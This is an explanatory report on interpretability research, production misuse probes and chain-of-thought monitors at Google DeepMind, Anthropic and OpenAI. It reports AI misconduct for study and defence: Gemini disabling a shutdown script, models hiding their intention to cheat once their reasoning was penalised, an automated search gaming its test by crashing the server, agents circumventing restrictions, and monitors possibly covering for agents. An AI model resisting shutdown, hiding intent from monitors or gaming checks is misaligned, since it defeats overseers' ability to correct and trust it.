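Developers could give internal evidence more weight by deciding beforehand which results would change their conclusions. For example, they could agree to disregard a behavioural score if suppressing test awareness made the new model misbehave more often than its predecessor. Under that rule, the honeypot score for the finished Sonnet 4.5 would still have counted, but the earlier snapshot would have failed the check in some settings.

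## Why interpretability teams changed their aims

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic used to have a more ambitious goal than helping with audits. They wanted to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means breaking a network into parts people can understand and explaining how those parts produce its behaviour. Google DeepMind's team stopped treating this as its main goal during 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026.

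### A task that sparse autoencoders lost

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged mainly by how accurately they could reconstruct activations from a few features. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, because he could not tell from a better reconstruction score whether the tool was useful.

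The team then chose a task that people outside interpretability would care about, which was detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the prompt contains a jailbreak. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation, then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked dangerous. For example, a prompt might quote a harmful request but only ask the model to repeat it in capitals. A detector that reacted to alarming words would wrongly flag these prompts.

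The simplest detector was a linear probe. It multiplies each number h in the activation by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

If the score is high enough, the probe flags the prompt. A sparse probe does the same using only a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers expected this limit to help with unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with fewer features should learn fewer chance patterns from the training data.

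The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A sparse probe with one feature could not even fit the training data. One with about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did significantly worse on the new prompts than the probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information the detector needed.

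The autoencoders did help the team debug the data by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed those differences, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned the formatting. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods could detect this sort of problem about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they described repeatedly getting promising results from sparse autoencoders, then seeing the advantage disappear when they looked harder for a good simple method to compare them with.

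Marks objected that the detection task was a poor test, since even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce a detector that worked better on new prompts. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones, because this uses the understanding the tool provides. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is something people need to detect, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had missed the right concepts.

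The experiment is strong evidence against using these autoencoders as detectors, but much weaker evidence against using them to discover problems nobody has thought of. In line with this, the team gave less priority to research on improving sparse autoencoders, partly because they had also performed worse than hoped on other tasks, but kept them for exploring unexplained behaviour.

### Google DeepMind's new method

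Nanda, Engels and colleagues turned this experience into a general approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Researchers first choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and suits their skills. They then pick a proxy task, an objective task on current models that tracks progress on the larger problem. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't use the model's internals, and develop something new only if those methods fail.

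One of their investigations needed only the simple methods. Researchers had told Gemini 2.5 Pro that the system would shut down before the model finished a series of maths problems. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt said "please let us shut you down". This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read the chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

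The approach allows researchers to follow their curiosity. Nanda described staff looking through Gemini 3's reinforcement learning transcripts for anything strange. After about two weeks, researchers on such a project should check whether their findings help with an objective task. If not, they try another approach or project.

Nanda's favourite example was Anthropic's suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5, where subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another worked without a sparse autoencoder.

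### One measure for two teams

Proxy tasks also make it easier for interpretability researchers to work with testers. If one autoencoder reconstructs activations 5% more accurately than another, the people who run safeguards can't tell whether it would catch more harmful prompts. But if a detector catches 95 of 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flags two of 100 harmless ones, both teams understand the result and can compare it with the current detector's. They can also agree to drop a method. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers cut back their main line of work because of a result that a safeguards team could have checked.

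But a shared measure can mislead both teams. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that only detects when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss careful deception. Testers are probably the best people to prevent this, because they see new kinds of failure first. They could supply some of the test cases without showing them to the people building the tool.

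### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's team changed its aims a year later, for more immediate reasons. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety either at once or within 6 to 18 months. This research includes finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. The team also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training, but no longer only by breaking networks into components.

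Interpretability teams changed their aims largely because other safety work needed interpretability. Claude and other models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted and what in its situation influenced it. Lindsey expects models to do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning will reveal less. Anthropic also wants to predict how a training method will affect a model's alignment, which would be more useful than explaining any damage afterwards.

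These are good reasons to want better tools, but they don't show that the existing ones work. In Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents, the interpretability results were inconclusive, and the behavioural experiments did more to explain what had happened. The team is therefore relying partly on improvements it expects to make, and a horizon of 6 to 18 months leaves it fairly little time to make them.

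The two companies' methods also differ. Lindsey told Nanda, Engels and colleagues that objective tasks were useful for checking a finding at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. His group tends to start with an odd behaviour and try many tools until someone understands it. Google DeepMind's team thought this had worked unusually well for his group but doubted that most researchers could do the same without stricter checks.

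### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he described as a personal view. One of his arguments starts from the problem that a scheming model and a sincerely helpful one may give the same answers. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program with print statements, each of which reveals only a little. A debugger shows the program's state directly and often reveals that the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

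He also argues that understanding should stay useful for longer. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when a new kind of model will break it.

A reply to the essay adds that researchers who understood the cause of misconduct could correct it directly, without training against a signal that the model might learn to hide.

The main objection, which another reply makes, is that full understanding is probably impossible. A network contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. To answer even one question about it with certainty, researchers would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Also, when they switch off one part, other parts can take over some of its work, so a part that normally does a lot may look unimportant.

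*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when interpretability research provides a service, researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but are judged against black-box methods that avoid it. The projects that continue are then the ones that beat those methods, which may not be the ones that explained anything. The essay also argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented.

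Google DeepMind's researchers responded to the worry about crowding out by arguing that curiosity-driven work attracted too many people because researchers enjoy it. They thought moving some of those people to practical problems would improve the balance, though they agreed that part of the field should keep pursuing ambitious goals. Their argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, because Anthropic's team has also moved towards near-term work.

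### Whether single neurons are readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, gave the field's ambitious side new hope with his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata helped develop that view, but now thinks most neurons have one central meaning that researchers had failed to recognise.

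Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He says it detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and pointed flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Other neurons develop new meanings from their original one. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

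A neuron's positive and negative directions, called its poles, can have different meanings. According to passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata estimated in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The comparison with earlier work is less clear. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Sampling error on the 70% is only about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the increase. A looser standard might explain some of it, and thezvi warns against treating the two percentages as directly comparable.

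Cammarata also argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, because, as in a crossword, each answer limits the possible answers around it. If he is right, a team that starts by looking for "deception" may be choosing the harder route, since it has to find the concept among many neurons it doesn't understand. This argument challenges the pragmatic approach more directly than the percentages do.

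Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. He also doubts that labelling neurons can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when another neuron is also active. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, so even a perfect label for every neuron would leave much unexplained.

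Gao's reaction was apparently lukewarm too, even though he supports the ambitious aim. Goodfire has since published a second article with more measurements. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) explains that in one of them, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters praises the work but points out that nobody knows whether it applies to companies' private models, whose designs may differ. OpenAI may be able to find out. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

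### What each side would accept as evidence

Google DeepMind's team judges a method, however complicated, by whether it does better on a worthwhile task than a well-made simple alternative. Cammarata's labels would pass this test if, for instance, auditors who had them found hidden objectives more often than auditors who didn't.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes tests of the explanation itself. To test the explanation of a feature, researchers use it to predict when the feature will be active, replace the real values in the network with those predictions, and check whether the network performs as well as before. To test a circuit, the set of parts that supposedly produces a behaviour, they replace everything outside it with average values and check whether the behaviour survives. Gao admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues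 can devise, so researchers have to use weaker tests.

There has been progress by those weaker standards. A 2022 explanation of one simple language behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they trained new models to be easier to interpret, and it is unclear how well the technique would work on a model that a company already sells.

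Marks takes a position between the two, arguing that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. It may be most useful for problems where nobody can collect the data to train a probe. Suppose one model reports what it believes and another reports what it thinks the user believes. On questions where the user is right, both may give the same answer, so those examples can't teach a probe to tell them apart. A participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, since a company willing to spend heavily on interpretability could also spend heavily on creating better examples. Researchers could test this by planting a motive in a model, giving both approaches the same budget, and checking which one identifies the motive.

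## Moving activation probes into production

Probes are well suited to detecting misuse because developers can collect plenty of examples of it. Running a probe also takes very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations to answer the user. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described probes that screen traffic to their public models. OpenAI uses probes too, as the first layer of its internal monitoring.

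### From token scores to one verdict

The linear probe that beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests gives each token a raw score. The logistic function, σ, converts this into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in the token's activation. A raw score of 0 gives 0.5, 3 gives about 0.95, and −3 gives about 0.05.

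A probe scores each token, and a request can contain thousands of tokens, but the safeguard has to produce one verdict. The simplest method is to average the scores. Suppose each harmless token scores −2, each of the 20 tokens in a harmful passage scores 4, and the system flags any average above 0. In a 50-token prompt, the average is (20 × 4 − 30 × 2) / 50 = 0.4, so the system flags it. If the same passage appears in a 10,000-token document, the average is (20 × 4 − 9,980 × 2) / 10,000 = −1.99. A harmless document would score −2, so no practical threshold could separate the two.

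In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, met this problem when they trained probes at Anthropic to detect prompts about biological weapons. Their averaging probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, a language model that cost about 0.6% as much to run as the model it protected. They then kept the same training but combined the token scores, s, with a moving average, m:

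m_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 m_(t−1)

The verdict depended on the highest value m reached. Older tokens soon stop affecting m, so a short run of high scores raises it wherever the run occurs. The new version did better than a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the protected model, but not as well as one that used 9%.

Taking the highest value has the opposite weakness, because a longer input has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose each short window of text independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm. An input with 1,000 windows would then cause a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and an input with a million windows about 63% of the time. Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, so Google needed a probe that avoided both problems.

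### The Gemini study

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard for a classifier to identify because legitimate security work uses the same vocabulary. For example, a student might ask how the 2017 Equifax breach happened without planning an attack.

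The training set was small. Kramár and colleagues count 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. They also list harmless security questions as training data but leave them out of that count. They trained most of their probes without long inputs, because the activations for these do not fit in the training hardware's memory. Training one probe on long inputs cost 22 times as much.

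The researchers tested the probes on nine sets of prompts, each of which differed from the training data. The ordinary test traffic, for instance, came from a different Google product. They made long prompts by combining short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

#### Three ways to combine the scores

All three designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter list, y. They then combine the tokens differently.

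An attention probe, which earlier researchers had developed, learns how much weight each token deserves:

score = Σ e^(q·y) (v·y) / Σ e^(q·y)

The vector v scores each token for harm, and q rates its relevance. The sums run over all tokens. If 20 relevant tokens each have a weight of 100 and all others have a weight of 1, the relevant tokens provide about 17% of the total weight in a 10,000-token input but only 0.2% in a million-token input. The probe can therefore still miss a harmful passage if the text is long enough.

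MultiMax, one of the new designs, uses several scoring vectors, called heads. It finds the highest score that each head gives to any token and adds up these scores, so the rest of the text cannot dilute them.

The other new design, the maximum of rolling means, takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest as its score. Text outside that window cannot dilute the score, and one odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm.

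| Method | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless long prompts wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
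| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Final design from an automated search | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers all nine test sets. Flagging an ordinary harmless prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack and 25 times as much as flagging a harmless security question. The last row shows a prompted classifier, an ordinary language model instructed to judge the request.

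Both averaging and attention failed on long attacks. MultiMax caught nearly all of them but wrongly flagged one in 13 harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the maximum of rolling means for further experiments. It performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long inputs and didn't need the extra training.

In the main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have slightly lower weighted errors than the best probes, although the researchers write in places that these probes beat the language models. The probes' advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. The language models also did better on some unfamiliar attacks. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that an automated red-teamer had adapted, while Flash missed 14% and 21%.

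The small differences between the best probes probably mean little. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. When they simulated repeating this process, the chosen design beat the one from the automated search only 51% of the time. Both beat the linear probes almost every time.

#### Adding a language model

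The researchers then combined the probe with Flash. The system used the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining requests to Flash. When it sent Flash 8% of requests, its error was lower than that of either method alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. (An appendix gives this share as about 3% for the same setting.) Another setting still beat Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost.

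This works because the probe and the language model make some different mistakes. Passing more requests to Flash eventually made the combined result worse, because the probe's most confident classifications were already reliable.

#### Searching for designs automatically

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from a basic attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. The researchers estimate that it closed about half the gap between the original attention probe and the best possible one. Its better designs resembled MultiMax, which it had not been given.

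The comparison with the other probes is not entirely fair, because the search scored designs partly on some long inputs that the researchers otherwise used only for testing. They doubt this mattered much, since the design also did well on a different model with different data.

The search still needed close supervision. Some early gains came from random variation in the scores. When the researchers used AlphaEvolve to improve their red-teaming, it sometimes scored points by crashing the test server, because the scoring program counted a missing answer as a success. Such a search saves design time, but people have to use some of that time to check the test.

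#### What Google deployed

Google has added probes for cyber misuse to versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed this work, but they do not say which probe design Google deployed or what threshold it uses. The error rates in the table are therefore those of research prototypes, and the production system may do better or worse.

Few of the people needed for the project were interpretability researchers. A separate Google group, the Gemini Introspection workstream, worked with the researchers to put the probes into production. Nanda and Shah advised on the research. Cybersecurity experts labelled the data, and other colleagues supplied the instructions for the prompted classifier.

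### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

When Anthropic began studying probes, it already had a working but expensive safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described separate language models that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained these classifiers on synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model and raised its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

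In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three steps. First, they used one classifier to check each answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless out of context. This roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious weaknesses but increased computation by 50%. They then put a smaller classifier in front, so that the larger one processed only about 10% of traffic. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

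The probe uses activations from every layer of the protected model but needs very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

#### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

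This probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question about fermentation and only one later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, because it appears once with each label.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by giving more weight in training to positions where the probe's score was high. They first averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token could not decide the result, then weighted each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score. A position with a score of 4 therefore counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −3. This barely penalises the probe for a low score on the opening of a harmful conversation, but heavily penalises a confident false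 alarm anywhere in a harmless one.

Both changes reduced the number of attacks that got through, and using every layer worked better than using fewer. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It almost matched a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests.

#### The production system

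In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25. The classifier can override the probe, but only with a fairly confident score. Google DeepMind's combined system instead used only the language model's output for the requests it passed on to that model.

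Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial on real requests that normally does not change the answers users receive. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic uses the system to guard Sonnet 4.5.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first-generation design | Serious weaknesses found per million red-teaming attempts | Production requests refused |
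|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The table best supports the claim about cost. Replacing the first classifier with a probe cut the system's cost by a factor of about eight. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

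The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, a fall of 87%. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the first-generation design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the fall is about a third. The two-classifier system refused fewer requests than the one with the probe.

The evidence on security is also limited. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. If the system had been as weak as the two-classifier version, they would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one. Nobody found a universal jailbreak (one that worked on all eight target questions), but expert attackers outside the bounty programme had found some for the previous version.

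Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. That may be true, but Google DeepMind's probe missed twice as many adapted attacks as Flash did. The results don't contradict each other, because the subjects, models and attacks were different. They suggest that a probe needs its own red-teaming, as Cunningham and colleagues warned in their 2025 study.

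#### Later uses

Anthropic soon extended its use of probes to several kinds of cyber misuse, introducing these probes with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Carlini, Lucas and colleagues. The Safeguards team built them into its process for enforcing the company's rules. Carlini and colleagues warned that Anthropic might also begin to block malicious traffic in real time, which would hinder some legitimate security research.

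By June, blocking had become a condition of release. SC Media reports that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards used a probe first, then a classifier to make the final decision. Anthropic said its new classifiers also covered biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building competing frontier models.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

A classifier with a very low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The probe would flag 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

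| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | About 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second stage | About 86 | About 100 |

After the first stage, fewer than 1% of the flagged requests are harmful. If the company blocked every flagged request, it would inconvenience more than 100 legitimate users for every attack it stopped. The second stage keeps 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, which raises the share of correct flags to about 46%. It reads only about 0.1% of the traffic.

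This calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently, but both might wrongly flag a vaccine researcher's question about a dangerous virus. If the second stage kept 10% of the probe's false alarms instead of 1%, about 1,000 harmless requests would still be flagged and only 8% of flags would be correct.

It does less harm here when the probe and the second classifier miss the same attacks. Suppose the second classifier would miss five of the 100 harmful requests if it read them all. If the probe has already missed those five, the second classifier still flags all 90 harmful requests that the probe caught.

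Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe therefore seems to use partly different information, even though they trained everything on the same data. However, they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so it is weak evidence about whether the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

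At Anthropic's rates, 10 million requests would send 550,000 to the second stage and lead to 5,000 refusals. If only 100 requests were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic may accept this because the mistakes would affect fewer than one request in 2,000, while one successful request about a weapon could do enormous damage. It also makes sense to set the first threshold low, since the second stage cannot catch an attack that never reaches it.

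### What a running safeguard needs

A production system has to score a conversation while the user waits, whereas researchers can score it after it ends. A probe can score each new token as the model writes, while a separate classifier adds at least a short delay. Even an attention probe can keep up, since Kramár and colleagues showed that it needs to store only two numbers for each head and update them with every token. More elaborate probes can be somewhat slower. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that probes detected malicious requests better when researchers added a 29-token instruction to classify the text. The model can reuse its work on the user's request, but it still has to process the instruction.

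Each new model also needs a new probe. A probe's weights are fitted to one network's activations, and the same position in another network's activations may represent something else. A text classifier is easier to reuse with a new model. Training the replacement probe takes fairly little work, since developers can reuse the examples and labels. Setting the threshold and red-teaming the result probably take longer, which matters when a company releases three models in ten weeks.

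Kramár and colleagues save activations from one layer to disk, so they can try new probe designs without running Gemini again. Anthropic's probe uses every layer. Saving all those activations would take far more space, so Anthropic's researchers generate them during training instead. The additional layers give the probe more information, but experiments take more computing.

#### Thresholds

A threshold that works on a test set may fail on real traffic. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested probes on datasets they had not been trained on and found that the best threshold varied widely between datasets. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered detection of direct harmful requests from 70% to 65%, but lowered detection of malicious instructions in outside material from 67% to 53%, so a developer that checked only direct requests would have underestimated the effect.

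The choice also depends on how much inconvenience a company will impose on its users. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. It called this a safety margin and made it much larger than in earlier launches. Anthropic made the margin even larger for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards because the model was more capable, but it also improved the classifiers enough that they made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch.

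Researchers can estimate how many attacks and harmless requests a probe would block at each threshold. Choosing a threshold also requires judging how many harmless requests from biologists it is acceptable to block to prevent one attack, so someone responsible for both the product and its risks has to decide. Anthropic also uses offline monitoring, which lets staff look for misuse later without interrupting the user.

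#### Ownership and appeals

A safeguard needs people to keep it working after the research is published. At Anthropic, three people did most of the work of developing the probe. Cunningham and colleagues credit 14 people, including two of those three, with building the infrastructure for the probe and classifiers, and one other person with helping to monitor them on real traffic.

The changes to Fable 5's biology safeguards illustrate the maintenance involved. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, made new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic still blocked professional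 research in areas such as virology and toxicology.

Users need a way to report classifier mistakes. In June, Anthropic told them to use a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down button in its apps, or an appeal form for API requests, according to a statement in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. These reports help staff improve the classifiers, but they don't get the user an answer right away. Anthropic says that if Opus 5 blocks a request, the user can edit it and try again, or send it to a less capable model.

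False alarms can cost users money as well as time. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for some requests that it blocked before the model had written anything, including those in biology. It did this to discourage coordinated attacks and limited the charge to the categories with the fewest false alarms, but a legitimate researcher could still be charged for a blocked request.

Appeals show a company when its safeguard blocks harmless requests, but not when it misses attacks, because attackers who get through have no reason to report it. If staff adjusted the threshold only in response to appeals, they would keep making the safeguard more permissive. They also need a steady supply of missed attacks from red-teamers and offline monitoring to know when it has become too permissive.

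## Moving chain-of-thought monitors into production

The probes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use on public traffic are meant to detect people misusing a model. To check whether an agent is itself misbehaving, OpenAI has relied more on a second model that reads the agent's chain of thought. Its researchers showed in March 2025 that this could work, using one model to read another's reasoning and catch it cheating on coding tasks.

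The same study found that when researchers penalised the first model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating. A monitor that reads reasoning therefore depends on the people who train the model, who can ruin the monitor by trying to make the reasoning look better.

### Why penalising bad reasoning backfires

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 attempts at a task and writes down its intention in 90 of them. If training penalises those 90, the 10 silent cheats keep their full reward. If cheating also scores better than honest work, the silent cheats become the best-rewarded attempts, and training makes them more common. The monitor raises fewer flags whether the model has stopped cheating or only stopped writing about it, so researchers can't tell from the flags alone which has happened.

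OpenAI repeated the warning in October 2026, when it described its current monitoring. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, when a training sample sets off a misalignment monitor, the company keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged. If staff threw out every flagged sample, the model would learn only from the unflagged ones, including those in which it cheated without saying so. The monitoring is asynchronous, so training continues during an investigation.

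The drawback of this rule is that a cheat the monitor has caught still earns its reward, so training keeps reinforcing it until someone fixes the task or the grader. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from September 2026 in which OpenAI recommended cleaning up training data with AI agents and manual checks, and adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their environment. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader can then penalise a model for tampering with a test, which is visible in its actions, but not for writing in its reasoning that it intends to.

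Repairing a task is safer than penalising the reasoning because the repair removes the opportunity to cheat, whether or not the model would mention the cheating in its reasoning. Decisions about whole training runs, which OpenAI bases partly on monitor flags, are harder to classify. If staff kept changing a run until the flags fell, or trained several versions and kept the one with the fewest, they would be selecting partly for models that cheat without mentioning it. This pressure would be much weaker than the pressure from changing the reward on every sample.

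The monitoring staff can't enforce the rule alone. Many engineers write graders, and anyone who gives a grader the full transcript, including the reasoning, breaks the rule without meaning to, so the monitoring staff need to know what each grader receives. The training staff need to know which tasks encourage cheating, but they can't use the monitor's verdicts in the reward. This is a practical argument for OpenAI's decision to put safety and research under one vice president, who can impose the same rule on both.

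### Monitoring OpenAI's own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session after it ended. The model checked the agent's reasoning and tool use for conduct that conflicted with the user's intent or with internal rules on security and compliance.

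The monitor gave each interaction a severity level within 30 minutes of its end. When it found a possible problem, it alerted the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. People then investigated, and the arrangement was meant to limit how many sessions they had to read.

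OpenAI found that its models could too readily work around restrictions to finish a user's task. At that point, it had seen no sign of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation. When one model monitors another from the same family, both may share a fault, or the monitor may cover for the agent. To address this, OpenAI ran several monitors over each session, including older models.

Reviewing sessions only after they end works poorly for agents that run for a long time. If an agent works for 12 hours and does some damage in the first hour, an alert sent half an hour after the session ends comes at least 11 and a half hours after the damage. OpenAI had a similar problem in the summer with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use under monitoring, staff saw unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had not captured. They withdrew the model, wrote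 new tests based on what they had seen, and added monitoring that could pause a session and notify the user.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. It reported, in a passage thezvi quotes, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. thezvi praises OpenAI for withdrawing the model but objects that it restored access to a model that still tried to get round its restrictions. The safeguards may catch these attempts, but they don't remove the model's tendency to make them. The replay was also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying those same failures.

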